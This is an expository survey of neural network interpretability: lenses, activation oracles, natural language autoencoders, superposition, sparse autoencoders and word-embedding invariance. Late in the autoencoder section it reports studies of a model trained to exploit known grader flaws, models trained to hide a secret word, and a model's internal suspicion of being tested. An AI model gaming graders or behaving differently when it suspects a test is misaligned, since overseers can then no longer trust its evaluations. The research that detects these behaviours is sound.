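The team's informal forum post about the project describes a different experiment, whose numbers are not comparable with those above. An LSTM had to output only the number of live cells at the end. A decoder learned to rebuild the first board from the encoder's output and never trained on the final one. The correlation between decoded and true boards averaged between 0.73 and 0.93, depending on the number of steps and updates, with three to nine runs for each combination. This is a harder test in one way, because producing only a count depends less on keeping a whole board in readable form.

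### A failure on chess

Wichers and colleagues also tried the idea on a larger network trained on chess, but it did not work. According to the forum account, this was an existing AlphaZero-type network, which takes in a position and outputs a move and an estimate of who is winning. Without changing the network's weights, the team trained a decoder to display the current position from the first layer, and the position after the chosen move from the last layer that the two outputs share. They then applied the decoder to the layers in between, hoping to see positions that the network was evaluating.

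Most results looked like the current position with pieces added or missing at random. In one, a rook vanished and a queen appeared. A few layers gave legal queen moves, but not consistently. The adversarial loss made no noticeable difference.

The team leaves two explanations open. The network may not search through future positions at all, or it may do so in a form the decoder missed. They lean towards thinking that networks plan in more abstract terms than they use for their inputs, such as "attack the kingside", which doesn't specify where each piece stands. If so, the display used the wrong part of the chess vocabulary. The result can't show which explanation is right, because a decoder's failure doesn't show why it failed. There was a strong reason to expect a network to represent intermediate boards in Life, but a chess network could pick good moves without representing any future position.

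### The logit lens

A method for language models rests on the same assumption that one decoder can serve several stages of a computation. nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, called it the logit lens. In a transformer, each layer adds something to the vector it receives:

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which gives a score (or logit) for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word. The logit lens does this at an earlier layer ℓ, as if all later layers added nothing:

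LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W_U

LayerNorm is the rescaling step here. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the display could be a table with a row for each layer and the top-scoring token in each cell. For text ending in "GPT-3, an aut", the early guess was "oreceptor" and the later guess was "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". In a sentence that repeated an earlier phrase about plasma, the right word scored highest only in the last few layers.

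nostalgebraist also explained how the method could fail. One could rotate the vectors differently at each layer and adjust the weights to compensate, and the model would compute exactly the same thing, but W_U would turn the intermediate vectors into nonsense. Adding to a vector makes it easy for a network to keep the same format from layer to layer. It doesn't force the network to do so.

Other models do give poor results. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the last one the model had read. Even where the guesses look sensible, some words come up too often. The researchers averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the average of the model's final predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by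 about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer, a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts the correction to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. Belrose and colleagues found that erasing the directions in the hidden states that most affected the tuned lens also tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output. So the lens relies on much the same information as the model. But because it is trained on the final prediction, it shows the best guess that a simple correction can extract from an early layer, even if the model may not have made that guess yet.

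In early layers, the decoded tokens depend heavily on the choice of lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that the top guesses there are mostly very common tokens with the tuned lens, but mostly tokens outside the thousand most common with the logit lens. The paper attributes the rare tokens to the logit lens's inability to decode those layers. A reader who saw only one of the two displays could not notice the problem. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

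Anthropic's more recent Jacobian lens is another attempt to correct for differences between layers, and reports on it so far are mixed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* predicts that it will help suggest hypotheses but produce many false positives. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium.

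### Asking questions about activations

The lenses can only display single tokens. An activation oracle answers questions in sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained theirs on about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about instructions the model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. The question contains a placeholder for each activation vector v. After the oracle's second layer, the method rescales v to the length of the vector h already at that place, and adds it:

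h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

To test the oracle, the researchers needed activations with a known meaning that couldn't be found in the text. They used models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In the Taboo test, a model gives hints about a secret word such as "moon" but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. On another test, where the model follows a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%, but cleverly prompting the model worked better than either.

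A correct answer may still come from the oracle's own reasoning. Anthropic's summary of this work gives the example of a model that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle could put the clues together itself and report a belief that the model never had. It could also reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that, which Bauer and colleagues call text inversion. To discourage this, they split a model's written reasoning in two, took activations from the first part, and wrote training questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the words of the first.

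With this and other changes, the overall score on their tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They also found that asking the same question ten times is a simple way to filter out invented answers. On their Taboo test, 46.6% of single answers were right. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of the ten attempts agreed, 94.3% were right, but this left less than a fifth of the cases. Filtering helps less with answers that are too vague to be wrong. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, about half of the free-text answers in earlier tests of one set of oracles were too generic to check.

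### Descriptions trained by reconstruction

An oracle's training requires questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder needs none, because its verbalizer V, which describes an activation vector h, learns from how well its reconstructor R recovers h from the text. Training reduces the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

over many activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of this error to the error from always guessing the average activation. A value of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, since a choice of words can't be nudged slightly in the way a number can: it writes descriptions, and training makes those with a smaller error more likely.

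The formula has no term for readability or truth. Gibberish would score well if the reconstructor could recover the activity from it, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved.

Two additions keep the text readable. The first is a warm start before the main training. Claude Opus 4.5 reads pieces of text and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce such lists from activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the lists, which already explains 30 to 40% of the variance. The second is a penalty during the main training, which grows as the verbalizer's probabilities for the next word move away from those it had after the warm start. Šekrst and Geld note that this penalty holds the verbalizer to its original style of writing.

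Like the adversarial loss in the Game of Life, the warm start and the penalty keep the output recognisable to a person, whether or not it is correct. They also largely determine the domain, because the verbalizer starts with another model's guesses about what matters in a text, and the style of those guesses persists throughout training.

### How accurate are the descriptions?

Readable text could still carry a private code between the two parts. To test for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so it seems to depend on the ordinary meaning of the words. A code is still possible in principle. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small autoencoders on artificial stories whose contents were known exactly. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor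 came to rely on false wording that a separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored.

It is harder to establish whether the descriptions are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check statements about the input text, and found that the verbalizer makes false statements at a substantial rate that stays roughly flat during training. Statements about the general theme are right more often than names and quotations, and statements that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more reliable. On average, deleting a true statement harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to identify individual errors.

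Other tests gave similar results. Using an autoencoder for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives. Only about 2% of the changes clearly worsened the reconstruction, though the true share is probably higher because the method misses some real effects. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructor to score descriptions. It scored the description of the right activation above a description of another one in all 320 comparisons. But it scored the right description above a copy with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance with just 35 cases. A good reconstruction is therefore evidence that the description has the right subject, but only weak evidence for any particular detail.

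Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a direct reward for true statements during the last 50 rounds of training, and checkable claims became substantially more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training, the text became vague and full of hedges, presumably because vague statements are seldom false.

Better reconstruction doesn't always mean more useful text. All the test scores rose during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem or to reveal when a book was written.

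Still, the descriptions can reveal information that is missing from a model's answers. Bazzani and Mossing prompted Qwen3-8B to guess the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of a few of its own activations than with the text itself. Part of the improvement may come from the verbalizer, which is another trained copy of Qwen3-8B and could be making the inference itself. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of each Taboo model. The descriptions of the difference contained the secret word for most of the models.

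Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description to mention a rhyme with "mouse" instead, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the next line with the new rhyme. This is good evidence that the activation affects the rhyme, but weaker evidence that the original description was accurate, since adding a vector made from the word "mouse" might make "mouse" more likely even if the original description was wrong.

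In a more practical test, an automated investigator had to find out why a specially trained version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for example by putting chocolate in every recipe. The model had learned that graders have certain flaws and was exploiting them. According to Anthropic, investigators that had the autoencoder but not the model's training data discovered this 12 to 15% of the time, and those without the autoencoder did so less than 3% of the time. The autoencoder's own training texts never mentioned these flaws. But the autoencoder began as a copy of the odd model, so its weights already contained the information, and its descriptions may be based partly on those weights as well as on the activations.

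The most important uses concern beliefs that nobody can check directly. Judging by the descriptions, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, but in less than 1% of real conversations. The share fell or stayed level when researchers made test prompts more realistic, and rose when they pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with being tested. Šekrst and Geld object that the same results would appear if the model's internal state represented only how artificial a prompt looks, with no belief about tests. Separating the two explanations would require prompts that look artificial but that the model has good reason to think are real.

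## What counts as a feature in a neural network?

A display has to describe some parts of a network's activity, and fluent output from a decoder doesn't settle which ones. The usual choice is the network's features, roughly the units of what it represents. But researchers don't agree on what those units are. Depending on the definition, the same small layer can contain two features, three or an unlimited number.

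### The rival definitions

In ordinary statistics, a feature is a property of the input, such as a patient's age. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) starts with units in image classifiers that respond to things people recognise, such as curves or dogs' snouts. These examples suggest defining a feature as a human-understandable property of the input that the network represents. The paper objects that this definition would exclude a chemical structure that nobody understands yet, but that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) also rejects the requirement that features be understandable to humans. It cites images that fool a classifier because of changes too small for people to notice, which suggests that networks use patterns people don't.

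Without that requirement, a feature could be any function of the activations, which is too broad. If "cat" and "car" are features, so are "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", which look like mixtures of features. Bereska and Gavves exclude mixtures by requiring that a feature can't be broken down into simpler independent factors. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) accept the permissive approach. They define a feature as a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin, and leave it to experiments to test whether it means anything.

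The simplest candidate for a feature is a single neuron. This makes sense only in a privileged basis, where the network's operations treat each unit's axis differently from other directions. Applying an activation function to each unit separately creates such a basis. Word embeddings and the vectors that the logit lens decodes have no privileged basis, because one could rotate them and adjust the weights to match. Even in a privileged basis, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

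Elhage and colleagues mostly use another definition, in which a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. A property that shares a neuron with others in a small network can therefore still be a feature. They admit that the definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply, because researchers usually can't train the larger network to check.

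Others define a feature as a direction in the space of activations. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents concepts by directions and their strengths by distances along them. If feature i has direction W_i and strength x_i, the activation vector is

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Features can be complicated functions of the input, but the step from their strengths to the activations has to be linear. This format is a reasonable one to expect because a unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum, so it can read a feature stored along a direction in one step. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which directions are the best representation of every concept, from a weak version, in which they are the best representation of only some concepts. They consider the weak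 version well supported and find substantial evidence against the strong one, including some from recurrent networks.

Under a more ambitious definition, features are the computational primitives of the network's algorithm, like the variables that a programmer tries to recover from compiled code. These primitives are hard to identify because several descriptions can fit the same weights. In a small network trained to add numbers as on a clock face, researchers first described one layer as multiplying sines and cosines, but later found that it approximates an integral. Almost all confirmed primitives come from toy networks like this one.

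Barez and colleagues try to cover many of these cases by defining a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. Even a perfect predictor of refusals would only qualify if changing the structure also changed whether the model refuses. It isn't clear whether a person has to understand the feature, because their discussion ties features to human-interpretable concepts but their definition of a concept includes information with no natural human description.

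### Three features in two neurons

Superposition makes the choice between these definitions matter. Elhage and colleagues studied it in a network that squeezes n input numbers into m hidden units and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction for input i. The ReLU activation function replaces negative numbers with zero. Each input is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. With five inputs of varying importance and two hidden units, the trained network stored only the two most important inputs when none were ever zero. When inputs were zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the directions in each pair opposite each other. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

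Three inputs and two hidden neurons are enough to see how this works. Place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−½, 0.87), W₃ = (−½, −0.87)

We read an input back by taking the dot product of its direction with h, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. The bias b is zero.

| Active inputs | Hidden activations | Readings before ReLU | After ReLU |
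|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−½, 0.87) | −½, 1, −½ | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | (−½, −0.87) | −½, −½, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, 0.87) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one input is active, it causes interference of −½ in each of the other readings, and the ReLU removes it. When two inputs are active, the network still identifies them correctly but halves their strengths. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the result is the same as if none were active.

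Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the inputs are active. Suppose each input is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, independently of the others. The triangle's expected squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to store two inputs perfectly and always guess the average for the third, with an expected squared error of p(1 − p). At p = 0.05, the triangle's error is about 0.004, compared with 0.048 for the alternative. At p = 0.5, the triangle is worse, at 0.56 compared with 0.25. The errors are equal at p = ⅓, so the triangle is better for inputs active less than a third of the time.

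Elhage and colleagues also calculate how much of a dimension each feature gets. The formula divides the squared length of a feature's direction by the sum of the squared overlaps of all the directions with it. Here each feature gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔ of a dimension, so the three features together use exactly two dimensions. A layer with m dimensions has only m perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with m.

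The definitions give different counts for the same triangle.

| Definition of a feature | Features in the triangle | Must a person understand it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human-understandable property of the input | Up to 3, depending on what the inputs mean | Yes |
| Any function of the activations | Unlimited | No |
| Single neuron | 2 | No |
| Direction that stores an input | 3 | No |
| Element of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary | 3 or more, depending on its size | No |
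| Irreducible region, possibly with several dimensions | 3 | No |
| Neuron in a large enough network | 3 | No |
| Computational primitive | 3, if later steps use the three outputs separately | No |
| Predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it | At least 3 | Unclear |

We can learn little about what this network stores by counting its neurons. The first neuron happens to line up with input 1, but the second is positive for input 2 and negative for input 3. If we rotated the whole triangle, both neurons would respond to different mixtures of inputs, but the outputs would stay the same.

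The count in the last row is "at least 3" because the second neuron satisfies the definition for input 2, even though W₂ points in a different direction. Raising the neuron's activation raises the reading for input 2, and a positive value predicts that input 2 is active. Barez and colleagues accept that a structure that passes their test may be only one of many that represent the concept.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with enough neurons for every feature, so finding such neurons doesn't prove superposition.

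### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

In the toy network, we know the three directions because we chose them. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to find them in a network where nobody knows them. Researchers run a large body of text through the network, record the activation vector h at one layer for each token, and train a second, small network on these vectors. It has an encoder and a decoder:

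z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary elements, each of which is a direction in the original space. The code z lists how strongly each element is active, and ĥ is the reconstruction. There are usually many more elements than dimensions in h, but training should leave most entries of z at zero. The standard loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many elements or large values, and λ sets the balance between them. Training normally keeps each column of W_dec at length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns, without using fewer elements. The penalty also tends to make the entries of z too small. Some newer versions avoid this by keeping only the k largest entries and setting the rest to zero.

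The triangle shows why the penalty helps. Suppose only one input is active at a time, always with strength 1. A dictionary made of W₁, W₂ and W₃ reconstructs each vector with one element, for a penalty of λ. A dictionary with four elements, pointing both ways along the two neurons' axes, can also reconstruct every vector, but it needs ½ of one element and 0.87 of another for each of inputs 2 and 3, so its average penalty is about 1.24λ. The loss is therefore lower for the three directions that the network uses than for the neurons' axes, even though the autoencoder was not given the number of inputs.

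In real language models, many dictionary elements respond to one recognisable thing more consistently than neurons do, and changing some of them changes the model's output in the expected way. Other elements fail, and in a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50% of the elements can be inactive almost all the time. Barez and colleagues also describe absorption, where an element for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a separate element for "short" includes part of the first element's direction. Anyone using the first element to detect words starting with S would then miss "short".

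### Why the dictionary is not unique

The loss is lower for a more compact code, which doesn't always separate the inputs. If inputs 1 and 2 of the triangle are often active together, h is often (½, 0.87). Reconstructing this from W₁ and W₂ adds 2λ to the loss. A fourth element pointing in that direction would add only λ, so a larger dictionary can lower the loss by including an element for "1 and 2 together". A dictionary with one such element for each pair would have six elements for three inputs.

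Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give a similar example with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six elements, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, and use only the blue square element. The researchers tested whether real dictionaries contain a canonical set of units, meaning a unique and complete set whose units cannot be divided further.

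To test completeness, they compared eight autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 elements. They compared the direction of each element in a larger dictionary with its closest match in a smaller one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Adding elements with a similarity below about 0.7 to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstruction, so it had missed something. Adding elements with a higher similarity tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. In the dictionary with 1,536 elements, 657 had no close counterpart in the one with 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

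Researchers tested whether the elements of a large dictionary could be divided further by training another sparse autoencoder on their 49,152 directions instead of on the model's activations. This autoencoder had 2,304 elements and used about four for each direction. It broke the direction for "Einstein" into parts that included science, famous people and Germany, but also words starting with a capital E. The parts accounted for 55.47% of the variation among the directions. Given only descriptions of a direction's parts, a language model picked the description of that direction from five options in 73% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

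The evidence that every large element is a compound is weaker than the evidence against completeness, because almost half the variation remained unexplained and the test's four wrong answers were chosen at random, which made them easy to rule out. Splitting the Einstein direction also doesn't show that GPT-2 computes "Einstein" from those parts. But the results are evidence against the idea that training a larger dictionary will eventually give the one correct list. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

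Barez and colleagues report that, even at a fixed size, often fewer than half the elements recur when training begins from a different random starting point. Common and clearly interpretable elements tend to be stable, while rare ones vary. In theory, this kind of training can recover the true directions if they are close enough to perpendicular, but related concepts in a language model probably overlap too much for that. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the subspaces that the elements occupy can recur between training runs even when the individual elements don't. This suggests a group of elements may sometimes be a better unit than a single element.

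### Features with more than one dimension

A single number for a feature's strength can't describe everything that has parts or an order. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define a feature as a function that assigns one or more numbers to some of the inputs. It is hard to distinguish a single two-dimensional feature from a pair of one-dimensional features.

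Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude roughly are, or parts that never occur together, as with dog breeds. In the triangle, when only one input is active at a time, the points lie on three separate rays, so the plane reduces to three one-dimensional features. Real activations don't meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers score each candidate by how dependent its two dimensions remain under every rotation and by how many of its points fall within a thin band.

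Engels and colleagues applied this method to sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, grouping elements with similar directions into 1,000 clusters. In three of the clusters, activations for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century lay in order around circles. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th when sorted by a combination of the two scores. The team had already picked them out by eye, so the ranking shows that the scores can be used to recognise such features, but not how many exist. They don't know why they found so few interpretable ones.

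A circle could exist without the model using it. GPT-2 has a weekday circle but correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions like "Two days from Monday is", when random guessing would average 7. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. In those two models, the researchers replaced the starting day's position on the circle with another day's and set the rest of the activation at that word to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answers towards the new day almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation. This is good evidence that both models use the circle for this task.

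Engels and colleagues also found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this interpretation on Llama 3.1 8B in *Spokes, not a Ring* and found little support for it. Different clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. They also gave the model sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation up to halfway towards the next or previous day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while equally large pushes in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

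The spaces between days don't seem to represent uncertainty either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the ring instead of around it. Pushing the activation around the ring at an early layer produced small changes near each day and rapid changes in between. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the ring is better described as seven spokes. They caution that small changes near a point may not reliably show that the point is a distinct state for the model. They also note that weekdays are discrete anyway, so a ring for colours might still be continuous.

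Seven perfectly straight spokes would be reducible under the strict definition, for the same reason as the triangle's three rays. One could then count them as seven features in two dimensions, but a list of seven would leave out the calendar order that the models use in weekday arithmetic. The circle is still evidence against the linear representation hypothesis's claim that each concept has a single direction. It is consistent with the hypothesis's other claim, that activations are sums of features, because a sum can include two-dimensional terms.

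### Are features found or imposed?

Some evidence suggests that features exist in networks before anyone looks for them. Separately trained vision models develop similar curve detectors, and changing the position on the weekday circle changes the answers predictably. But in the toy models, the experimenters supply the features, and a sparse autoencoder returns a dictionary of directions whether or not the network was organised that way.

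Joshi and colleagues argue that a trained dictionary shows only that a sparse description reconstructs the activations well. Other descriptions may fit the same data, and which of them researchers can rule out depends on the experiments they run. Hu and colleagues similarly recommend treating the choice of unit, whether a neuron, a direction or a larger structure, as a hypothesis. In the brain's prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers excluded the neurons that individually responded to a task and could still read information about the task from the remaining neurons together. Finding selective neurons therefore doesn't show that single neurons are the right unit.

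Features can be partly found and partly imposed. The triangle's weights make it return three separate values when one input is active at a time, however we describe it. But whether "1 and 2 together" should have its own entry depends on what the description is for.

Talking about features without specifying a purpose can mislead. Suppose that a network names coloured shapes. We could describe it with six properties (three colours and three shapes), with nine combinations, or with a separate entry for each picture it has seen. All three descriptions can predict its answers on familiar pictures. When it sees a blue triangle for the first time, the six properties still give a prediction, but the list of familiar pictures does not. The nine combinations can also be useful, for instance to sort thousands of test pictures into nine groups, within each of which the network should behave alike. We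 can't decide which description contains the real features without specifying the purpose.

Whether a representation is linear also depends on how its features are defined, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle. No fixed direction gives a day's angle, but two directions give the angle's cosine and sine. The network is the same under either description, so anyone claiming a counterexample to linearity has to specify the feature and explain why the alternative doesn't count.

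### What a display ought to show

If features are human-understandable properties, a display should name each property in words the reader knows and include examples where the network misidentifies it. If any function of the activations counts as a feature, the display has to state which function it uses, because calling it a feature adds no information.

If features are neurons, a line of text coloured by one unit's activation is the right kind of display, provided that the basis is privileged. Otherwise the choice of unit is arbitrary, and so are the rows of a heat map. If features are directions, the display should show the component of the activations along each one. In the triangle, that means three bars instead of two, including any negative values, because the interference is part of what the network stores, even though the ReLU later removes it. Under the definition based on a larger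 network, the display should also have three bars, but they should show the values after the interference has been removed, because that network would have a separate neuron for each input.

A display of dictionary elements should give the size of the dictionary and show how much of the activation the elements fail to reconstruct. Marking the elements that recur in a second training run would also help. A two-dimensional feature, such as the one for days of the week, needs a plot of the plane, since a single coloured bar would hide the order of the days. The plot should show the individual points, because a smooth ring drawn through the seven clusters suggests intermediate values that the network may not use.

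A display of computational primitives has to show both activations and the operations that connect them, so it is more like a flow chart than a heat map. Under the definition by Barez and colleagues, a display has to show, next to each feature, how well the feature predicts the concept and how much altering it changes the output. The GPT-2 weekday circle would predict the name of a day well, but there is no sign that altering it would change the output much in weekday arithmetic, which GPT-2 can hardly do.

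## Are the dimensions of a word embedding features in a recurrent language model?

A recurrent language model receives each word as a list of numbers, and researchers have long called those numbers features. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) gave every word a "word feature vector" and described its length as the number of features. The paper used 30, 60 or 100 features per word for a vocabulary of about 17,000 words. Its network was not recurrent, but the paper notes that a recurrent one could take the same vectors as input.

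Their explanation of why the vectors help relies on how close whole vectors are to each other, not on single dimensions. A model trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" should also give "A dog was running in a room" a fairly high probability. It can do this if the vectors for "dog" and "cat" are close, because a small change in the input changes the network's output only slightly.

Turian, Ratinov and Bengio (2010) write in *Word representations* that each dimension of a word embedding "represents a latent feature of the word", which they hope captures something useful about grammar or meaning. Elsewhere they say only that a dimension might have a grammatical or semantic interpretation.

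Calling a dimension of a word embedding a feature can mean that it is an input variable of the network, which is true by construction. It can also mean that the dimension represents something by itself, such as whether the word is plural, so that a person could interpret it without the rest of the vector. A patient's age in a medical table is a feature in both senses, which may be why the two are easy to confuse.

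Turian and colleagues' experiments support only the claim about input variables. They gave the embedding dimensions of a word and its neighbours to programs that find names and phrases in text, and the programs became more accurate. Each program computes a weighted sum of the dimensions, w·x. If we rotate the embeddings and the weights in the same way, every sum stays the same, so we can't infer from the improved accuracy whether the individual dimensions mean anything.

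Even a perfectly readable dimension would describe only the word, not its context. A display that colours a text by one embedding dimension gives every "bank" the same colour, whether the text is about rivers or money.

### Rotating the embeddings

Because word embeddings have no privileged basis, Elhage and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to analyse their individual axes. For a recurrent network, the proof that they have none is short. Let R be any matrix that has an inverse, such as a rotation. Replace every embedding x by Rx, and replace the matrix W, which reads the embeddings, by WR⁻¹. The network then computes

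(WR⁻¹)(Rx_t) = W x_t

so the current word contributes exactly what it did before. The hidden state starts at zero in both versions. If the two versions agree on h_(t−1), they also agree on the next hidden state, h_t, because every term in its update rule is the same. By induction, they agree at every step, and since the output depends only on h_t, they make the same predictions for every text. In an LSTM, several matrices read the embedding, one for each gate and one for the new content of the memory cells. Each of them needs the same factor R⁻¹, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

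Suppose four words have two-dimensional embeddings. The first dimension is 1 for animals and 0 for vehicles, and the second 1 for plurals and 0 for singulars. A hidden unit applies the weights (2, 1) to them. If the embeddings are rotated by 45 degrees, the weights must change to about (0.71, 2.12) to keep the unit's input the same.

| Word | Original embedding | Rotated embedding | Input to the hidden unit, in both versions |
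|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 2 |
| cats | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 3 |
| car | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| cars | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 1 |

After the rotation, "cats" and "car" both have the value 0 on the first axis, so a reader can't tell them apart from that axis alone, although they differ in meaning and number. The hidden unit still receives 3 for one word and 0 for the other, because its input depends on both axes.

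The information about animals now lies along a diagonal. The dot product of a rotated embedding with (0.71, 0.71) is 1 for "cat" and "cats" and 0 for the other two. So if a feature is a direction, the rotated embedding has the same two features as the original. If a feature has to be a single dimension, the original has two readable features and the rotated version has none, although the two networks behave identically.

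This proves that the network's behaviour can't be evidence that the axes of its embedding are meaningful, so anyone who says that dimension 17 represents number has to examine that dimension directly. The axes of a particular embedding may still be meaningful, as the original axes in the table are.

### More freedom than rotation

R can also stretch or skew the space. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (Carrington, Bharath and Preston, 2019) studies this for methods such as word2vec and GloVe, which learn embeddings from the words that occur near one another. A recurrent model can use such embeddings as a fixed input instead of learning its own. The methods learn one matrix for words and another for contexts, and their training objective depends only on the product of the two. Any invertible matrix can therefore transform the word vectors without changing the objective,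 as long as its inverse transforms the context vectors.

For embeddings with 100 dimensions, we can choose all 10,000 entries of this matrix freely, as long as it has an inverse. Of these 10,000 degrees of freedom, 4,950 correspond to rotations and reflections and one to the overall scale, none of which change the angles between word vectors. The other 5,049 do change the angles, and so change the cosine similarity that researchers normally use to decide which words are alike. Carrington and colleagues conclude that one embedding may look better than another in tests based on cosine similarity largely because of an arbitrary choice among equally good solutions.

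The same problem affects a recurrent model's input embeddings. In the example, the cosine similarity of "cat" and "cats" is 0.71. If we stretch the plural axis by a factor of three, "cats" becomes (1, 3) and the similarity falls to 0.32. If we also divide the second weight by three, the network's behaviour is unchanged. *Visualizing Representations* (2015) recommends comparing representations by the distances between their points, because swapping neurons or rotating the representation doesn't change those distances. But stretching an axis of the input embeddings does change them, even when the network's behaviour stays the same.

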